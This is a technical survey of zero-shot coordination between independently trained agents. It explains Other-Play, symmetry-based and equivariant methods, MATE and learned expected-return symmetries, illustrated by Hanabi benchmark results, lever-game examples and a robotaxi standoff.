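# Zero-shot coordination between independently trained agents: the main methods and what limits their scale

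## What zero-shot coordination asks of agents that never trained together

Zero-shot coordination is the problem in multi-agent machine learning of getting separately trained agents to cooperate well the first time they meet, with no chance to communicate beforehand. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem, and most work on it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour through trial, error and numerical reward. Coordination is difficult because a task often has several equally good solutions that are incompatible with each other. For example, two robots on a collision course are safe if they both swerve right or both swerve left. A robot that has practised only with its own copy will have settled on one side by chance, and a stranger may have settled on the other.

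Traffic is the standard example. Hu and colleagues had in mind autonomous vehicles from several firms that meet every day in new situations. In October 2026, a video from Austin, Texas, showed a Waymo and a Zoox robotaxi stuck facing each other in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and a Tesla Cybercab stuck with them. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, then moved back and forth without breaking the deadlock. Each car ran its own firm's software and could not communicate with the others. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, adds that two-car standoffs had happened before and that the cars' training had prepared them for human drivers. One video doesn't show how often this happens. Using a single supplier would not necessarily prevent it either,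 since Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, cite an earlier incident in which two Waymo cars failed to coordinate with each other.

Software agents now meet in the same way. In the AI-assisted code editor Cursor, agents that run on language models from different providers work together on the same code, as Hayler and colleagues note. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on a maze that two agents had to solve together. Each agent received a copy of the maze with roughly half the cells hidden, and the two talked until they agreed on a route or ran out of turns. Models that were strong alone did reliably worse when paired with an identical copy of themselves, and the results of mixed pairs depended heavily on which model spoke first. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi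 and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models, given tools to test and revise their own code, write game-playing programs that cooperate well with separately written ones.

### The game, the policy and the two scores

Researchers usually describe the shared task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which is a cooperative game with partial information. At each step, each agent receives its own observation of the game's state, which may be incomplete, and chooses an action based on what it has seen and done so far. The combined actions produce a single reward shared by all agents and move the game to its next state with probabilities fixed by the rules. Because the reward is shared, a low score can come from poor play or a mismatch between partners, but not from a conflict of interest.

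A policy is the function that maps what an agent has seen and done so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. In a two-player game a joint policy $\pi = (\pi^1, \pi^2)$ has one part for each seat. Its score is the expected total reward,

$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

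The usual training method is self-play, in which one learner controls both players and improves them together. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but that success depends on a property of two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In those games, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so a player can use half of one optimal solution against half of another and lose nothing. Cooperative games lack this property. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the swerving robots, which crash half the time when they come from separate self-play runs, even though both could have slowed down.

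Cross-play measures the damage. Let $A$ and $B$ be two independent training runs of the same method, which yield the joint policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$. The cross-play score puts one agent from each run into the game and averages over the two ways of seating them:

$$\mathrm{XP}(A,B)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\right].$$

The expectation is taken over the randomness of training. A high self-play score with a low cross-play score usually means that each run has developed private conventions, which are ways of acting or interpreting actions that work only because both partners use them. Pairing agents from separate runs of the same method is also called inter-seed cross-play, after the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Inter-algorithm cross-play is a harder test that pairs agents from different methods. Chirra and colleagues describe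 high inter-seed cross-play as necessary but not sufficient. If agents trained by the same method can't coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, but agents that can may rely on a way of playing that no agent outside the method shares.

A good policy is not enough for good cross-play, because the partner's designer has to arrive at a compatible one independently. Research on zero-shot coordination therefore studies the learning rule, the general training procedure that takes in a game and outputs a policy. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers whose agents will meet in games that nobody can list in advance, and ask "what learning rule should these designers agree on?"

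### The lever game

The smallest example in the literature has two strangers and ten levers. Each stranger pulls one lever without seeing the other's choice. Both receive 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no names or positions that both strangers could refer to, so neither can do better than choose at random, and the expected score is 0.1.

Now suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine give 1.0. A self-play agent learns to choose one of the nine, since it can always match itself there and score 1.0. But the nine levers are indistinguishable, so a partner that picks among them independently will match its choice only 1/9 of the time, for an expected score of about 0.11. Both players can identify the 0.9 lever from the rewards alone because it is the only one with that value, and if both choose it, they each score 0.9.

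Randomizing between the two options does not help either. If each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the expected score is $0.9p^2+(1-p)^2/9$. This function is convex, so its maximum is at one of the endpoints, and it equals 1/9 at $p=0$ and 0.9 at $p=1$. Always pulling that lever would therefore remain the best choice if it paid any amount above 1/9.

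Hu and colleagues ran this game with 30 seeds per method. Self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-Play, which trains an agent with partners whose lever labels have been shuffled, scored 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs. Agents that succeed at self-play would never choose the 0.9 lever, because a pair that trains together can earn more by agreeing on any of the other nine.

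### What the designers may share

In zero-shot coordination, the designers may know the game and agree on a learning rule, but not on what the rule produces. They may not exchange policies or share labels for the states, observations and actions, since with shared labels they could solve the lever game by agreeing to "pull the third lever". The rule must also be general, because an instruction written for one game would amount to a policy. In the original version, the agents also get no records of each other's behaviour, and they meet only once, with fixed policies.

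Zero-shot coordination is easily confused with ad hoc teamwork, an older research problem in which a single agent joins a team of unknown teammates, such as a robot joining an existing robot soccer side. In ad hoc teamwork, the teammates may be of any kind, and researchers usually treat the problem as one of learning their habits during play. Zero-shot coordination assumes instead that the partner's designer was also preparing for strangers. Treutlein and colleagues use the lever game to show that this assumption changes the best choice. If the possible teammates all come from self-play, each pulls a 1.0 lever chosen by chance. The best response is then to pull a 1.0 lever too, which earns 1/9 of a point on average, while the 0.9 lever earns nothing because no teammate pulls it. Against a partner prepared for strangers, the best choice is the 0.9 lever. Designers who have agreed on a rule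 can satisfy this strong assumption, but a human partner has made no such agreement, which is why Hu and colleagues treated play with people as a separate question for experiment.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without talking. His best-known puzzle asks where to meet a friend you have lost in New York City. People can solve it because some places stand out, and Schelling called such a solution a focal point. But a place stands out because of its name, its history and a culture that both friends know, none of which appears in the game's payoffs. Zero-shot coordination removes these outside clues and leaves only the structure of the game, so the 0.9 lever stands out only through its payoff. This modeling choice fits some agents better than others. Language models read a game as text, so they see labels even when the designer wants to exclude them.

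### The label-free coordination problem

"No shared labels" was at first an informal idea, which Treutlein and colleagues made precise using isomorphism. Two games are isomorphic if some one-to-one relabelling of agents, states, actions and observations turns one into the other and preserves all rewards and probabilities, including the probability of each starting state. A symmetry is the special case in which the relabelling maps a game onto itself, such as swapping two of the 1.0 levers.

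Their label-free coordination game starts from a true game $D$. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy $D_i$, applies a learning algorithm $\sigma_i$ to it and obtains a joint policy. A randomly drawn isomorphism $f_i$ from $D_i$ to $D$ translates that policy back into the true game. Each designer then keeps only the part for their own seat, and the parts play together. For two designers the payoff is

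$$U^D(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\mathbb{E}_{D_i,\,f_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i\sim f_i^{*}\sigma_i(D_i)}\left[J^D(\pi_1^1,\pi_2^2)\right],$$

where $f_i^{*}$ stands for the translation. The label-free coordination problem is to find the single algorithm $\sigma$ that makes $U^D(\sigma,\sigma)$ as large as possible, or its average if there are several games. In the lever game, random relabelling scatters any rule of the form "take the third lever" over the nine equal ones, and it leaves the 0.9 lever identifiable.

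The exact version exposed a gap in the earlier theory. Hu and colleagues' informal proof that Other-Play solves the problem assumed that the method has only one best answer. Treutlein and colleagues built a game where it has two. The game has two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1, a mismatch loses 1, and after the first round each player sees which lever the other pulled. The players can only guess in round one, but if they match, they can then either both repeat their lever or both switch to the other one. Either plan averages 0.5, because the first round averages zero and half the time a sure point follows. If one player repeats and the other switches, every first-round match leads to a mismatch in the second round, and the average falls to −0.5. Shuffling the labels cannot separate the plans, because "repeat" and "switch" mean the same thing under any labels.

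Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by adding a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one that a shared scoring function ranks highest. In their experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights generated from a fixed seed. They proved that Other-Play with such a tie-breaker is optimal for the label-free problem, but took this as a reason to question the problem itself, because designers who share a random scoring function have indirectly agreed on an arbitrary convention, which the setting was meant to rule out.

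Another toy game strengthened their case. An extra chore in the last round makes the two players distinguishable, so the formally optimal policies have one arbitrarily chosen player change levers after a mismatch. A sensible player with no prior agreement would randomise, but no optimal solution of the label-free problem can learn to do so, because randomising would score lower under the formal objective.

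Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed stricter rules. Designers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not labels, random seeds, parameters or code, and each must write and train a version alone. The paper concedes that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and it offers no formal version of the new rules. Its objection is still convincing, and it implies that a cross-play test is easier than the setting it represents when every run uses one laboratory's code and one set of training parameters.

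### When the designers do not have the same game

Both versions of the problem assume that the game is common knowledge: every agent knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that they know this, and so on. This is reasonable for a card game. In other settings, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, it means that all the designers must train in identical copies of one simulator, so they must have agreed on its details or exchanged its code. Designers who do not know each other can hardly do that. For example, rescue robots from different manufacturers sent into an earthquake zone will have different sensors and different models of the place.

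In Anwar and colleagues' noisy version of zero-shot coordination, nature draws a true game from a known distribution, and each agent receives a private, distorted copy of it. Only the distribution of games and the noise model, which describes how the copies are distorted, are common knowledge. The agents still have to act together in the true game. Anwar and colleagues show that this problem reduces to ordinary zero-shot coordination in a larger game, where the hidden state includes the identity of the true game and each agent's distorted copy is one of its private observations. This turns uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about the state, which existing methods already handle, so they apply without change.

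The test games were small. In one, players choose among three levers with payoffs drawn around a mean of 5. Each player sees the payoffs with random error added, and they lose 2 points if they choose different levers. A longer version runs for 16 rounds and lets each player see the other's last move. Self-play agents again did well with their own partners and generally badly with others. Agents trained on the noisy problem at one fixed noise level coordinated well with partners who had the same level. When the levels differed, they did only as well as if both players had the noisier information. Training across many noise levels removed that loss in the longer game. A player with perfect information and a partner with very noisy information scored about as well as two players with perfect information. This training made little difference in the single-round game because the players cannot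 share information.

A pair gains little if only one partner has had the broader training, so the designers must also agree to use it. Scores also fell as the number of players rose, and the experimenters managed to train no more than five together. Anwar and colleagues call the work preliminary and mainly a critique of the standard setup. Most of the field has kept the common-knowledge assumption, partly because researchers usually test on a game whose rules everyone can look up.

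### Hanabi

That game is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players in which you see everyone's cards except your own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a two- or three-player game and four in a larger one. The players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5.

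On each turn a player does one of three things.

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. At least one card must match. A hint uses up one of the group's eight information tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers one token, and the player draws a replacement. It is possible only when the group has fewer than eight tokens.
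- **Play a card.** If the card is the next one its colour needs, it goes on the stack, and a completed stack returns a token. If not, the card is lost and the group loses one of its three lives. Either way the player draws a new card.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when every player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. Each card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25.

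Hanabi players cannot give enough hints to identify every card. Bard and colleagues calculate that even two players can give at most 29 hints in a game, and fully identifying a card takes both its colour and its rank. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than it strictly reveals. When a player is told that a card is red, its colour is grounded information, which follows from the rules alone. The player may also infer that the card is playable, because otherwise the partner would not have mentioned it, but this is right only if the partner hints on that basis. Strong play depends on many such understandings, and separately trained agents can easily develop different ones.

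Hanabi scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in how they score a group that loses its third life. Under the published rules, that group scores zero. Bard and colleagues follow this rule but note that much earlier research let the group keep its points. Hu and colleagues also let the group keep its points, which they considered fairer to partners who have just met. In their test with 20 human players, the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points with its human partners, and the pairs lost all their lives in 45% of games. Had those games scored zero, the average could not have exceeded 13.75, even if every surviving pair had scored a perfect 25.

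### What a method may need

Agreeing on a learning rule is easy in principle, but running it may take resources that a designer does not have. Chirra and colleagues repeatedly point to four such requirements in their critique. The first is a list of known symmetries. Other-Play can shuffle card colours in Hanabi because the colours are known to be interchangeable, but in a less tidy task such symmetries may be hard to find. The second is access to a simulator that can be set to any chosen state during training and played on from there. Off-Belief Learning, which controls how agents interpret each other's past actions, needs this to generate imagined continuations of a game, but a robot's real kitchen can't be reset in this way. The third, which applies to some methods, is a policy pool, a set of already trained partners to practise with. Nobody yet knows how to build a pool that covers the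 partners an agent will actually meet. The fourth is heavy computation, often in addition to the other requirements. Every partner in a pool has to be trained before the main learner can start, and Off-Belief Learning builds its policies in a hierarchy of levels, each of which has to be trained separately.

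## Other-Play: training against partners with relabelled symmetries

Other-Play needs little more than a list of the game's symmetries. Hu and colleagues designed it as a small change to self-play that alters what the agents see but keeps the same learning algorithm. For each training episode, each agent draws a random symmetry of the game. The program uses that symmetry to relabel everything the agent observes, and translates its actions back before they take effect. Both players still run the same policy, but each sees the game under its own labels, so a habit that depends on a particular label no longer raises their reward.

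The rules of Hanabi treat the five colours alike, so each of the 5! = 120 ways to order the colours gives a symmetry of the game. Shuffling the ranks would change the game, because players must build each stack upwards from 1. Suppose an agent uses a red hint to mean "discard your oldest card". In self-play, its copy learns to obey. In Other-Play, a hint that looks red to the sender may look blue to the receiver in one episode and yellow in the next, so the receiver can't learn a special response to red. The hint still tells the receiver which of its cards share the hinted colour, because those cards are relabelled in the same way.

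This relabelling is a form of data augmentation, in which researchers train a network on altered copies of its data so that it learns to ignore the alteration. Developers train object detectors on pictures from many camera angles for the same reason.

### The objective and the proof

Self-play looks for the joint policy whose two parts score highest with each other:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi^1,\pi^2).$$

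Other-Play relabels one of the parts at random before scoring the pair:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, $\phi$ is drawn uniformly from $\Phi$, and $\phi(\pi)$ is the policy $\pi$ relabelled by $\phi$. The relabelled policy takes action $\phi(a)$ after history $\phi(\tau)$ with the same probability that $\pi$ takes action $a$ after history $\tau$.

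Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a small game that separates the two objectives. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the matching row and column:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-2&1\\-2&2&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Self-play finds one of two solutions worth 2 points, in which both players always choose action 1 or both always choose action 2. Swapping those two actions leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry. The Other-Play objective applies the swap to one partner half the time, so a pair that always chooses action 1 earns 2 half the time and −2 the other half, for an average of 0. The swap doesn't affect action 3, which always earns the pair 1, so Other-Play chooses it.

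The formula relabels only one player, while the training procedure relabels both. Hu and colleagues' proof shows that this makes no difference. It rests on two facts. Applying the same symmetry to both players changes nothing, because they are then playing the same game under new names. And combining every symmetry in $\Phi$ with one fixed symmetry gives back the whole of $\Phi$, with each member appearing once. Therefore

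$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi_2(\pi^2))\right]&=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2)))\right]\\&=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_2(\pi^2))\right]=J(\pi_\Phi^1,\pi_\Phi^2).\end{aligned}$$

The first step relabels both players with $\phi_1$. The second step replaces the combination of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ with a single random symmetry, which has the same distribution. In the resulting expression, $\pi_\Phi^i$ is a player that draws a random relabelling of $\pi^i$ before the game and uses it throughout. So the Other-Play score of a joint policy is its score when the two players break the game's symmetries independently, as separately trained agents do.

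From this, Hu and colleagues conclude that Other-Play is the best possible "meta-equilibrium", a choice of learning rule for each designer such that neither can gain by switching alone. They argue that without labels, a learning rule cannot favour a policy over its relabelled versions and must produce all of them equally often. Whatever rule a designer picks, the partner in effect faces a random mixture of relabelled policies. Other-Play picks the pair of mixtures with the highest return. Because the designers share the reward, a switch that helped one of them would produce a pair with an even higher return, which is impossible. The argument depends on Other-Play having only one best answer, which is not always true.

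### The 2020 results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi self-play. They also tested a version of SAD with an auxiliary task, in which the network predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. For each method they trained 12 models, using four network designs with three seeds each, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing.

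| Training method | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 23.97 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 15.32 | 18.28 | 23.93 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.65 | 21.09 | 24.09 |
| SAD with both | 22.07 | 22.49 | 24.06 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play while barely lowering self-play scores. But the auxiliary task alone improved cross-play more than Other-Play alone, even though it involves no symmetries. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the task encouraging all agents to act on grounded information. When the worst model in each group is left out, adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task gains only 1.4 points. The Other-Play agents with the simplest network coordinated almost perfectly with each other, while those with larger networks found a wider range of strategies and did worse in cross-play.

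To test the bots with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best Other-Play bot trained with both additions and one with an earlier self-play bot, in random order and with no information about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot, so that lucky deals would not distort the comparison. The Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 points and the self-play bot 9.15. The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three, a result that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.004).

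Pairs lost all their lives in 85% of games with the self-play bot and 45% with the Other-Play bot. If those games had scored zero, the Other-Play bot would still have had the higher average. Pairs with the self-play bot kept a life in only three games, so its average could not have exceeded 3.75, while the Other-Play bot's must have been at least 4.95. However, the self-play bot was a model downloaded from earlier work, so the two bots differed in more than the relabelling. Other-Play roughly matched a hand-coded bot designed for human partners, which averaged about 15 points in 2017, without anyone programming human conventions into it.

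### Where the symmetries come from

Hu and colleagues gave the algorithm a list of symmetries and left the problem of discovering them to future work. Discovering them is hard in general. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), cited in *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021), showed that for single-agent decision problems with discrete states, finding all the symmetries automatically is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks of points and links are the same apart from the names of the points. Treutlein and colleagues note that the same holds for Dec-POMDPs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, prove similar results for games in which every player moves once, but the problem becomes tractable if the search is limited to symmetries that exchange the players. All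 these results assume a complete description of the game, and Hanabi has too many states to write out.

One reply is that people often know the symmetries already. Tewolde and colleagues argue that exact symmetries are common in settings that humans design, and anyone who reads the rules of Hanabi can see that its colours are interchangeable. Later methods instead learn approximate symmetries from play.

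Other-Play also has difficulty with games that are only nearly symmetric. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, two players earn 12 points if they both choose yellow, both choose blue or both choose green, and 10 if they both choose red. Other-Play chooses red, for the same reason it chooses the 0.9 lever. If the three higher payoffs are instead 11.9, 12 and 12.1, swapping any of the colours changes the game. Other-Play then has no symmetries to relabel and chooses the colour worth 12.1, as self-play would. This works if both players know the payoffs exactly. If they are even slightly unsure of them, red may again be the sensible choice, as the economist Eric van Damme argued in 1997. Other-Play still chooses the colour worth 12.1, because it is given only one exact version of the game.

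### Conventions that survive relabelling

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on a shuffled label. Hu and colleagues found such conventions in their plain SAD agents. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and an agent from another run took the same hint as a signal to play the second card. Training with Other-Play eliminated these conventions, but one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours turns one colour hint into another, so this convention works as well under Other-Play as in self-play. An unfamiliar partner who takes the hint literally will not play that card.

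Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to their Hanabi implementation of Other-Play, which shuffled only colours. Shuffling card positions as well would hide which card is the fifth, but agents could still use the convention "play your newest card". The auxiliary task is a more promising remedy because it rewards the network for working out what its cards are. However, it still allows secret codes, and the objective itself does not favour a literal reading of a hint over an arbitrary one.

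### Ties between equally good policies

Other-Play can also have several equally good solutions that don't work together, such as "repeat" and "switch" in the two-round lever game. When Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies on this game, the runs split 51% to 49% between the two plans. Cross-play averaged −0.03, although either plan scores 0.5 with a partner that follows the same one. With ten levers, the tie between the plans disappears because "switch" no longer identifies a single lever, so only "repeat" works. A small change in the game can therefore create or remove a tie without the designer noticing. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties, as well as imperfect training, explain some of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

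The tie-breaker is a shared random network that scores records of play. To keep labels out of the records, the program renames actions in order of appearance: the first action becomes 0, the next new action becomes 1, and so on. "Repeat" and "switch" then produce different records, whatever the levers were called. Choosing between two policies raised the cross-play score to 0.14, choosing among four raised it to 0.48, and choosing among eight raised it to the maximum of 0.50. This method requires several training runs for each agent.

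Only 4 of 20 random networks preferred "repeat", which Treutlein and colleagues consider the more reasonable plan. They suggest that a shared preference for simple policies could justify "repeat" without a random network. Designers could also keep whichever policy training produces most often. That might work in the lever game where one player has an extra chore, because 44% of runs ended in one kind of policy and no other kind exceeded 21%. A split of 51% to 49% is too close for designers to tell which policy is more common if they each train only a few.

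### Building the symmetry into the network

Training on relabelled games gives a network a reason to treat the colours alike but does not force it to. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, guarantee it through the structure of the network. Their policies are equivariant, which means that relabelling the history relabels the actions in the same way:

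$$\pi(\phi(a)\mid\phi(\tau))=\pi(a\mid\tau)\quad\text{for every symmetry }\phi\text{ in the chosen set.}$$

If such an agent would hint red in some situation, it must hint blue in the same situation with red and blue exchanged. To get this property from an ordinary network $\psi$, Muglich and colleagues use an operation called a symmetrizer:

$$S(\psi)(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}\,\psi(g\,x).$$

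The symmetrizer applies every relabelling in a set $G$ to the input $x$, runs the network on each version, translates each output back into the original labels and averages the results. Relabelling the input beforehand changes the order of the terms in the sum, and the output is relabelled to match. This requires $G$ to be a group, meaning that combining or undoing relabellings in $G$ always gives another relabelling in $G$. The symmetrizer leaves a network unchanged if it is already equivariant.

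Using all 120 colour orders would mean running the network 120 times for every move, so Muglich and colleagues used two smaller groups. One contains the five rotations of the colours arranged in a ring, and the other adds their mirror images, for a total of ten. A small group also reduces the need for a complete list of symmetries. Agents trained with the group of ten and then symmetrized averaged 16.08 in cross-play (standard error 0.42), compared with 15.32 (standard error 0.65) for Hu and colleagues' SAD agents trained with Other-Play on all 120 orders. The share of games in which the pair lost all its lives fell from 30.8% to 19.7%.

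The symmetrizer also works on trained agents without retraining. With the group of ten, it raised plain SAD's score from 2.52 to 3.61, and that of agents trained by independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns separately, from 10.53 to 13.62. The same Other-Play agents went from 15.32 to 16.48, which shows that relabelled training had not made them fully equivariant. Off-Belief Learning, already at 23.77, rose only to 23.89. If a network behaves very differently under each relabelling, the averaging can make it act almost at random.

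Equivariance does not address the other two objections. A policy that uses every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" is already equivariant, and so are "repeat" and "switch" in the two-round lever game, so the symmetrizer does not change any of them.

Muglich and colleagues also warned that average cross-play scores can change greatly with the seeds, the network design and even the number of processors used in training. A later experiment supports this warning. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), Muglich, Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Other-Play with all 120 colour orders raised the agents' cross-play score from 4.02 to only 8.61, while self-play stayed near 24. Forkel and colleagues report that the best cross-play between seeds in Hanabi now comes not from Other-Play but from PPO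 with an unusually strong incentive to act randomly during training, which needs no list of symmetries.

### MATE: adding a signal from the partner

In some games no option stands out, and players who treat equivalent options alike can only guess. If red is removed from the colour game, leaving three colours worth 12 points each, the best such players can average is 4 points. Tewolde and colleagues point out that repeating the game solves this, because each player can see what the other did. The players choose at random in the first round and keep their colour once they match. After a mismatch, each player tosses a coin to choose between its own last colour and its partner's. Their long-run average reaches 12.

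Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give agents something to watch even before they act. Their method, Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming (MATE), builds on Other-Play and imitates joint attention, the human ability to follow another person's gaze to a shared object. Each agent's network produces an attention map, a grid of weights showing how much it relies on each part of the image it sees. At every step, the agent receives its partner's previous map as an extra layer of its own image, translated into its own labels. An added training loss pulls its attention towards the objects that the partner will look at next. For agent $i$ with partner $j$ at step $t$, the loss is

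$$\ell_i(t)=-\sum_{e}q_j(e,t)\,\log p_i(e,t),$$

and training minimises its average over both agents and all steps. Here $p_i(e,t)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention that falls on object $e$. The target $q_j(e,t)$ gives more weight to objects that partner $j$ will attend to sooner. An object detector, needed only in training, keeps the agents from agreeing on a meaningless patch of background.

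Benintendi and colleagues tested this in a game with five cards. The agents have seven steps to point at cards, then each privately chooses one, and they score 1 if they choose the same card. Other-Play shuffles both colours and positions, so its agents match only by chance, about one time in five. MATE agents scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play. Removing the partner's map, the added loss or the relabelling reduced cross-play to chance. Without the relabelling, the agents still scored perfectly in self-play, so they had gone back to private conventions.

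The card game favours MATE, because an agent without the attention map can't see where its partner is pointing, so no learning rule that treats the cards alike could help it beat chance. Two more demanding games provide better evidence. In a foraging game where two agents must pick up each apple together, MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for ordinary PPO. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, MATE scored 132.2, compared with 116.8 for Other-Play, although the agents' fields of view overlapped for only 262 of 400 steps.

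MATE still requires known symmetries, and designers must agree on more than a learning rule. Their agents must also show each other part of their internal processing, in a format that both can read and map onto the same scene. The tested partners could do this easily because they shared a network design and differed only in their random seeds. Benintendi and colleagues did not test MATE with people, who have no attention map to send.

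## Symmetry-robust training when nobody supplies the symmetries

Other-Play and MATE both start from a list of the game's symmetries, and an incomplete list can leave much of the problem unsolved. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) trained agents for Yōkai, a cooperative card game in which players move face-down cards around a grid to group them by colour. Swapping colours or turning the grid by 90 degrees leaves the game unchanged. Other-Play scored 4.8 in cross-play when it used both symmetries, but only 2.1 with colour swaps alone.

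Two newer methods don't need a list of symmetries. One learns relabellings from agents that have already been trained. The other changes one setting of a standard learning algorithm so that separate training runs end in the same policy.

### Relabellings that keep good policies good

The first method comes from *Expected Return Symmetries*, in which Muglich and colleagues loosen the definition of a symmetry. A symmetry of the game must preserve every reward and every probability in the rules. An expected return symmetry only has to turn the best self-play policies into other policies that are equally good. If $\Psi$ is the set of all relabellings of states, observations and actions, the expected return symmetries are

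$$\Phi^{\mathrm{ER}}=\{\phi\in\Psi:\ \phi(\pi)\in\Pi^{\alpha}_{*}\ \text{for every}\ \pi\in\Pi^{\alpha}_{*}\}.$$

The reference set $\Pi^{\alpha}_{*}$ contains the policies with the highest self-play score among those that choose actions by the rule

$$\pi^i(a\mid\tau)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(Q^i_\pi(\tau,a)/\alpha\right).$$

Here $Q^i_\pi(\tau,a)$ is player $i$'s expected return from taking action $a$ after history $\tau$ if everyone otherwise plays $\pi$. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how random the choice is. Under this rule, agents take every action sometimes and better actions more often. If they took all inferior actions equally often, swapping a slightly bad action with a disastrous one would not change the policy, and the swap would wrongly count as a symmetry under the definition.

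Every symmetry of the game is also an expected return symmetry, but the reverse is not true. Muglich and colleagues show this with a two-action game. The players earn a point immediately if both choose action 0, a point one step later if both choose action 1, and nothing if they choose differently. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it is not a symmetry of the game. Other-Play therefore has no symmetry to randomize over, and separate runs can settle on different actions. But the swap turns one successful convention into the other, so it is an expected return symmetry.

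Under the looser definition, an agent trained to treat the actions as interchangeable can only guess between them, even though two designers who know the rules could use the timing of the reward to tell them apart.

The set of relabellings determines which partners an agent prepares for. With no relabellings, Other-Play is the same as self-play. An agent trained against every possible rearrangement of its policy would meet mostly incompetent partners and learn to play with someone who acts at random. Muglich and colleagues want a set that covers many ways of playing well and few ways of playing badly.

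### How the relabellings are learned

In Hanabi, each designer goes through the following steps alone.

1. Train six self-play agents from different seeds and freeze them.
2. Pick two of the 20 actions in two-player Hanabi and swap them for both players. There are 190 possible swaps, and the experiment used a random 64.
3. For each swap, train a small neural network to rewrite what the frozen agents observe, so that they score as highly as possible despite the swapped actions. If the swap exchanges "hint red" and "hint blue", for example, the network can succeed by exchanging red and blue cards in the observations.
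4. Keep the 11 relabellings with the highest scores.
5. Repeat the search on another 64 swaps with two extra requirements. A new relabelling should still preserve the score when combined with earlier ones, and applying it twice should restore the original observation. Again keep the best 11.
6. Train five agents with Other-Play on these 11 relabellings, and use the one with the highest return.

Step 3 maximises

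$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\Pi'}\left[J(\phi_\theta(\pi))\right],$$

where $\Pi'$ is the set of frozen agents and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the rewriting network. The agents' own weights do not change. The procedure needs only ordinary play, with no access to the rules and no ability to reset the game to a chosen state.

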